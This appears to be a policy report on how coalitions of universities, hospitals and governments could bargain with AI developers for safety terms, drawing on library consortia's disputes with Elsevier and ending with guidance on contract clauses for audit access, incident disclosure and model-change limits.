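Developers may want these customers for more than their fees. Universities, for example, introduce them to students who may keep using the product after they graduate. CSU's new contract lets students use ChatGPT for up to a year after graduation, and under the UC agreement OpenAI will work with university career centres. If 100,000 students graduated each year and 5% of them went on to pay $20 a month because they had got used to the product, each graduating class would add $1.2 million a year, and ten classes together would bring in almost as much as CSU pays now. Some of those graduates would have subscribed anyway,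 but others may choose the product at work, where the sums are larger.

A hospital's fees may matter less to a developer than being able to tell other hospitals that a respected one uses its model. If so, well-known institutions have more influence than their spending alone would give them.

Governments can affect sales far beyond their own purchases. Anthropic's executives told the court that the Pentagon's action put more than $150 million a year in defence contracts at immediate risk. They expected to lose between half and all of Anthropic's revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon, and said the damage to its reputation would spread to customers with no government ties. They had reason to stress the harm because Anthropic was suing over it. Anthropic's revenue then rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. The News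 International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company still warned investors in its prospectus about the government's attitude.

A university coalition could not reproduce most of that pressure. The Pentagon can make its contractors choose between its business and a supplier's products, but a university that cancels ChatGPT cannot force that choice on anyone else.

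How much a developer loses when a customer leaves also depends on the supply of computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing that cost much more than capacity bought years ahead, which suggests that it was running short. If a coalition had left then, Anthropic could have dropped some of the expensive capacity. Suppose that capacity cost three times as much as usual. The agency's usage would cost $45 to serve and bring in $60 after the discount, so Anthropic would be only $15 worse off without the sale.

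A coalition could soon have much more power than it had in the autumn of 2026 if developers end up with more computing capacity than they can sell. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, and it must pay much of that regardless of demand. Kahn points out that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at little notice. If demand fell short, Anthropic would already have paid for the capacity, so it would save little when a customer left and would lose nearly all of that customer's fee.

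Anthropic increasingly offers business customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that set a minimum spend. This protects Anthropic because an institution that accepts such a deal can't threaten to leave until the contract ends. CSU did better, getting a low price while keeping the option to leave each year.

### Where the buyers could go

Businesses can often switch developers without much difficulty. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to stronger rival models and partly to problems with how long Anthropic keeps customers'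 data from one of its own models. He is an outside commentator interpreting the accounts, but if he is right, customers will leave over a contract term as well as quality.

Some public buyers also have a second supplier. Federal agencies can buy from all three developers through OneGov, and California had a discounted Claude deal months before it signed with OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). An agency whose staff already use both products can threaten to drop one because it would still have the other.

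Switching AI vendors is hard for a university mainly because people have formed habits around the product and other software is connected to it. CSU is running 63 faculty projects that use AI to change how particular subjects are taught. If each of its 63,000 employees needed two hours to learn a replacement, at $50 an hour, the lost time would cost $6.3 million, about half the annual fee. CSU would also lose its discount. Its spokesperson told LAist that every other vendor's price was substantially higher. At $144 each, licences for just the 250,000 people with active accounts would cost $36 million a year. The discount therefore weakens CSU's threat to leave, both by reducing the revenue OpenAI would lose and by making a switch more expensive for CSU.

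AI built into other software is even harder to leave. A university could switch off Gemini but keep Google's email and documents, in which case Google might lose little or no revenue. The university would have to move everyone's files and accounts to put everything it pays Google at risk. A hospital is in a worse position, because replacing its patient-record system to get rid of one note-drafting feature would disrupt care. It would do better to ask the records vendor for a choice of models, which would make it easier to switch later.

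Buyers can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to download and run. One of the largest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is too much for any single AI chip, so a university would need several expensive chips to run one copy. Renting access to the model is easier, and Sacra notes that American companies such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keep none of the customer's data.

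Running an open-weight model would give a hospital some of the protection it might otherwise have to bargain for. The hospital could test the model as often as it liked, and no vendor could replace the version it had approved. But it would have no right to inspect Moonshot's laboratory or be told about failures there, and some public bodies may refuse a Chinese model wherever it runs. Threatening to switch to an open-weight model is most useful when bargaining over routine work that doesn't need the strongest model.

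An institution can do without AI, but it is much harder to make its members do the same. UC defended its agreement by saying that people across the university already used AI and that the deal put this use under terms it had negotiated. Two CSU professors quoted by Local News Matters similarly argued that some students would otherwise use the free version, which has weaker protection for their data. An institution that walks away from a deal over safety may therefore leave its students' data less protected.

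If CSU stopped buying ChatGPT, OpenAI might not lose any revenue, because some of the people covered might buy their own subscriptions. Sacra gives the price of a personal Claude subscription as $20 a month, about what CSU pays per user for a whole year of ChatGPT. If OpenAI charged individuals the same $20 a month, it would recover CSU's $13 million if 54,000 people, or 8% of those covered, subscribed for a year.

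### Whether a rival would promise more

Switching developers improves safety only if the new one accepts duties that the old one refused. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed the White House accord, so a university that switches between them gets the same voluntary promises. The companies' own policies may differ, but those are voluntary too.

Developers sometimes compete on promises. After OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign pledging to keep Claude free of them. An audit clause could attract cautious hospitals in the same way, and a developer that already admits outside evaluators could offer one fairly easily. But a coalition of buyers would have little success using the threat of moving to a rival to make Anthropic slow development. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down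 only if the whole industry does. It won't slow down alone because it fears losing business to rivals, and the coalition's threat would add to that fear.

To get an audit clause, the coalition would probably do best to have one developer sign before it threatens to leave another. It could offer its combined business to the first developer to accept the clause. The threat would then be believable, and the members would gain something by carrying it out.

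Recent events in California give developers little reason to expect public buyers to refuse to sign. California State University renewed its agreement with OpenAI in May 2026. On 16 November the state's attorney general sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it had failed to secure its models. The University of California announced an agreement with OpenAI three days later, and the state government announced its own on 4 December. The three buyers negotiated these agreements separately.

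## Refusing to renew: what library consortia won from publishers

The University of California (UC), which signed with OpenAI in November 2026, has refused a large supplier before. From January 2019 to March 2021 it had no contract with Elsevier, the world's largest publisher of research journals. Universities in Germany and Sweden also gave up their Elsevier contracts, and all three groups eventually got much of what they had demanded. Because they wanted free public access to their research as well as lower costs, these disputes are the closest precedents for a coalition that refuses to buy AI without a safety term.

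### How universities buy journals

A university library usually subscribes to a publisher's journals in a bundle that can cover thousands of titles. Many libraries negotiate through a consortium, which agrees the price and licence terms for all its members.

Journals are hard to bargain over because they are not interchangeable. A chemist who needs a particular article cannot read a different one instead, and only one publisher sells it, so each publisher has a near-monopoly over its own titles. Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, an economist who runs Berkeley's library and helped lead UC's negotiations, said that no American university could afford every journal, according to infoDOCKET's *Roundup* (2019).

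Publishers do compete for authors, though, because a researcher with a finished paper can usually choose among journals from several companies. The consortia used this competition by bargaining over publishing as well as reading. They demanded open access, which lets anyone read an article free while the publisher earns its money from a publication fee. They sought single contracts covering both access to a publisher's journals and open publication of their members' articles. Without such a contract, a university may pay twice, once to subscribe and again when its authors pay to make their articles free.

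### The University of California and Elsevier

The University of California's ten campuses produce nearly a tenth of American research and negotiate together. They wanted Elsevier to publish all their articles openly, keep giving their researchers access to its journals, and charge less overall. Library Journal's *University of California, Elsevier Reach Transformative OA Agreement* (2021) reports that Elsevier eventually offered open publication for most articles, but not in every journal and at a much higher price.

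The University of California's (UC's) contract with Elsevier ran out at the end of 2018, and UC ended the talks in February 2019, after eight months. Elsevier left access open until 10 July, then cut off UC's researchers from new articles and some older ones, according to The Scientist's *University of California Loses Access to New Content in Elsevier Journals* (2019). Over the next year, several other American research institutions dropped their Elsevier subscriptions.

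UC and Elsevier stayed in touch informally. In summer 2020 Elsevier proposed terms much closer to UC's goals, and formal talks resumed in October. The two sides announced a four-year agreement on 16 March 2021, and UC's access returned on 1 April, almost 21 months after Elsevier had cut it off.

UC won open publication as the default in most of Elsevier's journals, for about 4,400 articles a year. UC's libraries pay the first $1,000 of each publishing fee, and the whole fee if the author has no grant to cover it. Elsevier also took 15% off most fees. A few scholarly societies kept their journals out of the deal.

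The gain on price was smaller. UC put its saving at about 7%, but that is relative to what it would have paid if Elsevier's usual increases had continued. Its spending restarted at roughly the 2018 level of $13 million, so UC had skipped three years of increases but not ended them. The ceiling on its payments, $10.7 million in the first year, rises by 2.6% a year, close to the figure of about 2.5% that MacKie-Mason gave for Elsevier's normal increase.

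Elsevier had by then signed similar agreements across Europe and Asia, so it might have moved towards UC's position anyway. UC has since extended the contract through 2027. In its entry on the ESAC registry, which collects the terms of such agreements, UC reports a lower base cost and satisfactory data from Elsevier on what its authors publish. It failed to get limits on the growth of individual article fees or changes to the submission process that would lead more authors to choose open access.

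### Germany's Projekt DEAL

Projekt DEAL negotiates for German universities and research institutes. Its talks with Elsevier failed in 2018. About 200 institutions cancelled their licences, and Elsevier restricted their access from July, according to open-access.network's *Elsevier and DEAL sign open access agreement*.

Two of Elsevier's largest competitors then accepted national agreements, Wiley in 2019 and Springer Nature in January 2020. Elsevier was losing subscription fees, and researchers at DEAL's institutions published less often in its journals from 2018 onwards. German authors also cited its articles less.

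DEAL and Elsevier signed an agreement on 1 September 2023, more than five years after Elsevier cut off access (HRK's *The DEAL Consortium and Elsevier Announce Transformative Open Access Agreement for Germany* (2023)). It runs until the end of 2028 and gives participating institutions reading access and open publication. DEAL expected it to cover about 11,500 articles a year if 95% of eligible institutions joined, and to cost less than the old subscriptions, according to the agreement's ESAC entry.

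The DEAL Consortium lists two rates, and at the lower one institutions pay €2,500 for most articles. This fee rises 3% a year from 2025, which would take it to about €2,810 by 2028. An article in a Cell Press or Lancet journal that also sells subscriptions costs €6,450, with increases of 4%.

DEAL did not get all its members to commit to the Elsevier contract. Some had felt forced into the Wiley and Springer Nature contracts, so each institution could decide whether to join. One of the negotiators acknowledged in Times Higher Education's *Germany finally seals ‘milestone’ publishing deal with Elsevier* that, after five years without an Elsevier contract, institutions would not automatically have the money to join.

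### Sweden's Bibsam

In 2018, 29 universities and colleges and 15 government agencies bought Elsevier's journals through Bibsam, a consortium run by the National Library of Sweden. The Elsevier agreement had made up 35% of the consortium's turnover the year before. Bibsam demanded immediate open access to all its members' articles, reading access to 1,900 journals and a price it could sustain. Subscription costs had been rising by 3.75% a year, and Swedish authors' open-access payments to Elsevier had more than doubled since 2014.

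Before cancelling, Bibsam's leaders asked for and got the support of the country's vice-chancellors. The contract ended on 30 June 2018. To keep Elsevier from negotiating with members one by one, Bibsam's steering committee then advised members to refuse meetings with the company about journals. It also told Bibsam's negotiators to wait for Elsevier to make the first move (OA2020's *Recognizing our leverage*).

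Elsevier agreed to new terms in November 2019, after 17 months. Swedish authors could publish as many open articles as they liked in most of its journals, an expected 3,800 a year, and members got back their reading access. The subscription journals in Cell Press, Elsevier's most prestigious group, would take 100 open articles a year, enough for everything the consortium's authors published there. Bibsam estimated that its members would pay €1.7 million less in 2022 than they would have without the agreement. Sweden is a small customer for Elsevier, but Bibsam thought it highly unlikely that it would have received a better offer without cancelling.

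### The United Kingdom's Jisc

Jisc, which buys software and journals for British universities, got its latest agreements without a nationwide refusal to renew. Its contracts with the five largest publishers, Elsevier, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Sage, covered £112 million of spending and all expired on 31 December 2025. Jisc negotiated with all five at once and gave them the same requirements, according to Newcastle University's *Jisc Next Generation Open Access Strategy* (2025). Readers cannot substitute one publisher's articles for another's, but all five publishers depend on the same library budgets, so a publisher that held out for more money risked losing revenue to the other four.

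Jisc announced agreements with all of them on 22 December 2025, nine days before the deadline. The agreements cover reading and open publishing, and in a trial some journals will drop their per-article fees and become fully open once they meet certain thresholds. Jisc reported savings on past prices but gave no figure, and it conceded that some universities would be unable to afford the deals (Jisc's *Landmark publishing agreements for UK universities*).

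Each university could still decide for itself. By 6 February 2026, York, Swansea, Sheffield, Lancaster, Surrey, Kent, Essex and Sussex had declined the Elsevier deal, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Silent decoupling’ under way as Elsevier talks near crunch point* (2026). York, Sheffield and Surrey had been without an Elsevier deal since the start of 2025. Swansea also rejected Springer Nature's offer. David Prosser, who heads a group of research libraries, thought the number leaving Elsevier could be well into double figures, because many universities were leaving without announcing it. Most universities still signed, including Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh.

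Money was a large part of why the universities declined. Sheffield was cutting its library spending over three years, though it also cited doubts about commercial publishing (Times Higher Education's *Another three UK universities decline new Elsevier deal* (2026)). Some teaching-focused universities felt they were subsidising those that publish more. Elsevier said it was working individually with the universities that had declined, outside Jisc's framework. If it gave them better terms, other universities would have a reason to decline next time.

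The agreements also do not guarantee that every author can publish openly. Loughborough University (2026) suspended funding for articles in Wiley's fully open-access journals for November and December 2026 because of a limit in the Jisc–Wiley deal.

### How researchers managed without a contract

The universities could threaten to hold out because their researchers had other ways of getting articles. They could read preprints (versions posted online before formal publication), ask the author for a copy, or have their library borrow one from another library. MacKie-Mason estimated that legal routes took from a few minutes to a few days longer (infoDOCKET's *Elsevier Cuts Off University of California Researchers Amid Dispute* (2019)).

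More than 7,300 people answered the University of California's *UC poll on impact of loss of access to current Elsevier articles* (2020). A third reported a significant effect on their work, 44% some effect and 21% none. In the health sciences, 52% reported a significant effect. To get an article, people most often asked a colleague at another institution (37%) or found it online (27%), while 14% used interlibrary loans. Just over a quarter did not try to get the article.

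Only 14% of poll respondents wanted UC to do whatever it took to reach a deal quickly, though this rose to 24% in health sciences. UC's libraries and a faculty committee that supported the walkout ran the poll, and the sample was not representative. But *UC's termination of Elsevier contract has had limited negative impact* (Hwang, 2020) reports that UC librarians and researchers also said the loss of access had done less harm than expected.

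Swedish researchers were less forgiving when Bibsam surveyed them seven months after the cancellation. The survey received 4,221 answers. Of the respondents, 54% reported harm to their work, and 48% opposed the cancellation, while 38% supported it. Among those who had been unable to open an article, 42% had found at least one elsewhere online, and 42% had given up at least once.

Some of the copies were illegal. In the Swedish survey, 14% named Sci-Hub, which distributes pirated articles, as a source. In the Californian dispute, one complaint was that a senior library official had repeatedly pointed people to illegal sources. People may underreport piracy, so the surveys probably understate how much it helped the universities hold out.

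Holding out also saved money. Swedish institutions had been paying Elsevier more than €1 million a month. Nine months after cancelling, they were spending about €26,000 a month to get articles in other ways, and by September 2019 this had risen to €40,000. Elsevier lost roughly €17 million in fees over the 17 months, while the universities could wait without extra funds.

### Whether the deals strengthened the largest publishers

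The agreements may have made universities more dependent on the large publishers they were bargaining with. If a university's library has already paid Elsevier for open-access publication, researchers at that university can publish in Elsevier's journals at little or no personal cost. They may have to find the fee themselves if they choose a small publisher that has no agreement with the library. This gives them a reason to choose Elsevier, which makes its journals harder for the library to cancel.

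Germany provides some evidence for this. Elsevier's share of German articles fell while it had no agreement. After Wiley signed, the number of open articles from DEAL institutions in its subscription journals rose from 580 to 8,750 a year, according to the DEAL Consortium's *DEAL Wiley 2024 Contract*. Wiley would have published many of those anyway, but behind a paywall, so the increase overstates how many authors it gained.

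Chris Bourg, the director of MIT's libraries, objected to the per-article payments in UC's agreement. Under such payments, a university's bill tends to grow as its researchers publish more. Jisc complained about this in Times Higher Education before its 2025 negotiations, noting that the five large publishers accounted for 43% of British articles but only 29% of the world's. Its trial of journals without per-article fees aims to stop bills from rising with the number of articles.

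MacKie-Mason answered that UC had made ten agreements, with small and fully open-access publishers as well as large ones, so that authors had funding wherever they published. This approach requires a consortium to keep negotiating long after it has settled with the biggest supplier. An AI coalition that accepted a long contract from one developer in return for an audit would face a similar problem, because its members would find it harder to refuse the next renewal.

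### Bargaining over AI clauses

Since 2023 some publishers have added clauses that restrict how subscribers may use articles with AI. Such a clause might prevent a researcher from training a model on thousands of chemistry papers, even though the university has paid for access. Consortia that once argued mainly about price and open access have therefore had to negotiate these restrictions too.

The library consortia first agreed on a position. ICOLC (2024), an association of about 200 consortia, stated in March 2024 that AI clauses should permit every lawful use for non-commercial research and teaching. It opposed unenforceable restrictions and new liability for users' actions, and it wanted long contracts to allow revisions as the law and technology changed. Jisc, Bibsam and the DEAL consortium endorsed the statement. Three months later, Jisc's *Guidance on resisting restrictive AI clauses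 in licences* (2024) advised British universities to reject AI clauses in their own contracts too, because a united position would strengthen Jisc's negotiations. It advised them to propose narrower wording if a publisher refused.

The results varied. *AI license language with major publishers* compares licences that began in 2024 and finds AI clauses at only four of 22 publishers. Elsevier was one of them, and its customers got quite different terms:

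| Customer | AI use allowed under Elsevier's 2024 licence |
|---|---|
| Hungary | None |
| Ireland, Sweden and Finland | Tools hosted only for the subscriber, which pass nothing to outsiders |
| Switzerland | The same, plus outside tools whose providers agree not to train on the articles |
| Canada | Most uses, but only limited extracts in outside companies' tools, and only for research |
| Oregon State University | Tools hosted only for the university, with no training on the articles |

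Of the six national consortia, only Hungary's is missing from the list of organisations that endorsed the ICOLC statement. This is weak evidence that endorsing it helped, because some of these licences may be older than the statement. Canada's consortium also got Elsevier to agree to periodic reviews of whether similar customers had received better terms. These reviews let one consortium benefit from what another wins without the two negotiating together.

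UC bargained for broader rights. Samberg's *Artificial Intelligence Part 4* describes how it responded to a publisher that wanted to stop researchers from training any outside company's AI tool on its articles. The negotiators listed real projects the ban would have stopped, including a tool that extracts the properties of chemical compounds from papers. They also pointed out that European law already protected this kind of research, so the publisher had to allow it there and could do the same in California.

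In March 2025, Elsevier and the University of California (UC) signed a compromise, the *Fifth Amendment to Elsevier Subscription Agreement* (2025). UC's researchers may use their own AI tools and outside tools that do not generate content, as long as they do not build a competing product or pass the articles to others. They may also train an outside company's generative model, but only under a licence that keeps the trained model within UC. If an American court decides that the law allows broader uses, the two sides must negotiate a revision in good faith. Oregon State had already obtained a similar promise, but no right to train outside models. UC is a much bigger customer, but it also signed later, when publishers had more experience with these clauses.

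Other publishers have conceded less. In February, UC's faculty committee on libraries, UCOLASC (2026), welcomed acceptable terms from Elsevier and Springer Nature but complained that some publishers still wanted to ban AI training or charge extra for it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, But Fair Use Prevails* reports that some publishers have told libraries they cannot waive a ban because they plan to build their own AI tool and sell the rights back. A supplier that expects to earn money from a right will be harder to persuade than one that is only being cautious.

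In all these cases, the universities were resisting a new restriction on themselves, whereas an AI coalition would be asking the supplier to accept a new duty. If a library's negotiations over an AI clause stall, it may be able to keep its old terms until the next renewal, but an AI buyer that fails to get an audit clause has no contractual right to an audit.

### Publishers as sellers to AI developers

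News publishers can also negotiate with AI developers together, but as sellers. They own articles that developers want for training models or answering questions, and they can refuse to license them. Some of the largest have preferred to negotiate alone. Axel Springer made an agreement with OpenAI in 2023, and News Corp did the same in 2024.

Other kinds of publishing offer clearer examples of collective sales. In Britain, publishers approved an addition to the licences that businesses and public bodies buy from the Copyright Licensing Agency. It lets staff copy published material into prompts for AI tools. The addition took effect in May 2025, and publishers received their first payments in March 2026, according to ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions*. Organisations that use AI pay for the licence, which does not cover training. In October 2026, research publishers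 agreed to supply 20 million papers to an AI start-up that pays for each use (Times Higher Education, *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up*, 2026).

A buyer coalition can copy the way these sellers organise, with one body that holds a mandate from its members and offers everyone the same terms. It would also have the same trouble keeping large members from making private deals. But it would lack the leverage publishers get from being able to withhold their articles, because a university that buys AI can withhold only its money and its users. The publishers' leverage is also uncertain, since a developer may not need their consent if a court treats training on published articles as fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. At least one court has found training to be fair use, in a case against Anthropic.

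In the Elsevier dispute, UC could remind the company that it depended on UC's authors. University researchers also write much of what AI models learn from, but UC cannot use this as leverage with developers in the same way. UCOLASC (2026) concluded in June that the only certain way for authors to keep an article out of commercial AI training is not to publish it.

### How far journals resemble AI

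An AI model is easier to replace than a journal in one respect, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can do much of the same work, whereas no other publisher sells the missing article. But a reader who loses access to a journal can often get the same article from its author, while nobody can borrow a developer's private model from a colleague at another university. Library consortia therefore needed only a slower way to get the same articles, while an AI coalition needs an acceptable rival product.

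The interruption would also be more sudden, because an AI service may stop the day the contract ends, along with any software that depends on it. Swedish universities kept their access to articles published from 1995 until the cancellation, so at first they lost only new ones. Bibsam's leaders thought this access and the vice-chancellors' support were the two things that made cancelling possible. AI buyers could ask for something similar when they first sign, such as six months of continued service at the old price if a renewal fails. Buyers can easily neglect this. UC's current Elsevier agreement does not automatically let UC keep reading the articles after it ends, although UC can buy that right separately.

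Open access already had support among librarians and academics, and the Swedish government had made it a national goal. Even so, nearly half of the Swedish respondents opposed the cancellation, and British universities disagreed over who was subsidising whom. AI buyers have no comparable agreement on what a safety audit should cover. If their motives look mixed, the developer may not take the demand seriously. In 2026 some universities left Turnitin, which makes plagiarism-detection software, after it changed how it used students' data. Its chief executive, Chris Caren, conceded that it had explained the changes badly, but argued that some universities were using them as an excuse to save money (Times Higher Education's *Turnitin chief* (2026)). A supplier that believes this will offer a discount without changing the disputed term.

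What buyers demand may matter most. Open access took away Elsevier's control over who could read UC's articles, but it cost the company little money, because publishing fees replaced subscription fees. An audit brings a developer no new income unless the buyers pay for it, and its findings could be costly. The AI clauses are a closer comparison, because Elsevier gave up some control without getting a new fee. But it kept the most commercially valuable part by barring UC from releasing any outside company's generative model trained on Elsevier's articles. A developer would probably bargain the same way, letting a university test the product it buys but keeping inspectors away from models still in training.

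## Writing audit access, incident disclosure and deployment limits into a contract

A developer can agree to an audit and still sign a clause that gives inspectors very little access. The contract has to specify what the developer must do, how buyers would find out if it didn't, and what they could then do about it. Developers' standard terms specify few of these points, and they apply to every customer that has not negotiated better terms.

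### What customers get by default

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer Claude "as is". In the main text, Anthropic gives customers no right to inspect the company and does not promise to report safety failures or to warn them before it changes a model. A separate addendum covers personal data. Customers can get security audit reports, such as SOC 2 reports, from Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm checks how a company protects its systems and its customers' data, but does not test whether a model might deceive its users or break out of a test environment.

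The main terms place the duty to report security problems on the customer, which must promptly tell Anthropic if someone compromises its account.

If Anthropic breaks the contract, a customer can usually recover no more than it paid in the previous 12 months. For one of the fictional universities in the pooling example, that limit is $500,000. The university could not claim for lost data or the cost of a replacement service. Anthropic may change the terms or end the contract with 30 days' notice, and the customer may leave at any time.

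OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 was slightly more generous. Once a year, customers could ask for OpenAI's latest independent security audit. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI had to tell the customer, which then had five business days to decide whether to cancel. A new model that was more capable but less safe would not have triggered this right. Damages had the same 12-month cap, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A new version of the agreement (OpenAI, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, but under the older one, most changes to its terms did not affect order forms already signed.

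Customers can also audit OpenAI themselves, but only to check how it handles their data. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* allows this at most once a year, and where the law permits, OpenAI may send a summary of its own audit reports instead. The results are OpenAI's confidential information, so a university could show them to its own staff and contractors but not to another university in its coalition. Anthropic's confidentiality terms would have the same effect on an unpublished audit report, so a coalition's contract has to name every member as a permitted recipient of audit results.

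The safest place for a safety clause is an order form that the developer signs. In OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the order form overrode all the other documents, while terms on the customer's purchase order had no effect. With Anthropic, the clause should also state that it remains in force if the standard terms later change. OpenAI has accepted a limit on such changes before. Under a 2024 agreement that a reseller offered to government customers, it could not impose material changes to its policies on a customer that had not agreed to them.

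### The parts of a working clause

A safety clause needs a trigger, a duty, evidence, a deadline and a remedy to pass the four tests of an enforceable commitment. The table gives an example of each, with illustrative figures.

| | Audit access | Incident disclosure | Deployment restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A year has passed since the last audit | Staff have good reason to believe an incident has happened | The vendor wants to replace the model |
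| Duty | Admit the inspector and let members have the findings | Tell every member what happened and who may be affected | Keep the approved model until the buyer accepts the new one |
| Evidence | The report, with a list of refused requests | Dated alerts and preserved logs | A version number and test results |
| Deadline | 30 days to review the report before members receive it | 72 hours, then a full account within 30 days | 60 days' notice |
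| Remedy | Members withhold part of their fees | A fixed payment for each day of delay | The vendor restores the old model or lets the buyer leave free of charge |

Buyers most easily forget to require that vendors keep evidence. A hospital that has only the right to hear about incidents "promptly" cannot tell whether the vendor found out yesterday or three months ago. If the contract also requires the vendor to keep its alerts and logs, an arbitrator can check when the vendor found out.

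### What developers already let auditors see

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access than their standard customer terms included. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and how staff used AI.

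In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A coalition's contract could make a disagreement like that trigger an obligation, such as requiring the developer to answer the auditor in writing within 30 days.

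In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it called employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower pilots for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

#### Who inspects

Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models, should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Buyers could copy these criteria into a contract almost unchanged.

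A developer's power to approve individual inspectors is more of a problem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a developer could use them to keep out an inspector it finds too strict. A contract can name several acceptable organisations in advance and require the developer to give written reasons for rejecting anyone they send.

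Some outside evaluators do work that doesn't meet buyers' needs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a university could not rely on it to learn whether OpenAI had kept a promise.

#### What they may see

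A right to "appropriate" access is too vague to enforce. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses that word without specifying what it requires. A contract should list the models, records and people an inspector can reach.

The pilots at OpenAI provide most of the items for such a list. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It may read the models' unedited reasoning, a selection of internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training runs. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

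The omissions are just as useful to someone drafting a clause. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a skipped test might well keep quiet because of that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

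Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

#### Who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though the developers supplied or will supply the computing. The work can be cheap. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic used about half a year of one person's time. If a year of an expert's time costs $400,000, that is roughly $210,000, or just over $1,000 each if 200 universities split it. Apollo Research's pilot is bigger. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, which would cost $800,000 at the same rate, or $4,000 per university.

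A coalition could easily pay for an audit from members' dues, but offering to do so would gain it little bargaining power, because the developer would still have to commit staff time and risk an embarrassing finding.

#### Who may publish

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. However, the company had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had affected the evidence.

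OpenAI's agreements have similar terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so customers would see less than the committee does.

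Buyers probably cannot get all of that material either. Public universities and government departments are often subject to freedom-of-information laws, so a developer has good reason not to send them trade secrets, but they may not need them. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all disclose when restrictions have weakened their conclusions. A contract can let members withhold part of their fees if the auditor reports that a redaction or a refused request prevented it from reaching or explaining a conclusion. Members would be relying on the auditor's judgement, but they could detect a failure without seeing the redacted material.

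Contracts also need to limit how long developers can delay the publication of findings. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but not for a finding that staff skipped a test. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly separates specific, fixable security vulnerabilities from broader flaws in a model's behaviour. A contract could allow a longer delay for vulnerabilities and a fixed 30 days for everything else.

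All these agreements are between a developer and an evaluator, so a university cannot insist that OpenAI invite Transluce back in 2027, even though OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment then. The university would have to make continued access a condition of purchase in its own contract.

### Which incidents to report

An incident clause has to cover serious events that have not yet hurt anyone. A hospital would want to know if its note-drafting tool had opened records without permission, even if no patient was harmed, but it would not want an alert every time the tool misspelled the name of a drug.

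Incidents that affect the buyer directly are the easiest to define. They include unauthorised access to the buyer's data or accounts, and any action by the developer's models against the buyer's computer systems. The vendor should report these quickly and with enough detail for the buyer to protect itself. American health privacy rules already require vendors that handle patient records to report breaches to hospitals, but allow up to 60 days, which a contract could shorten to 72 hours.

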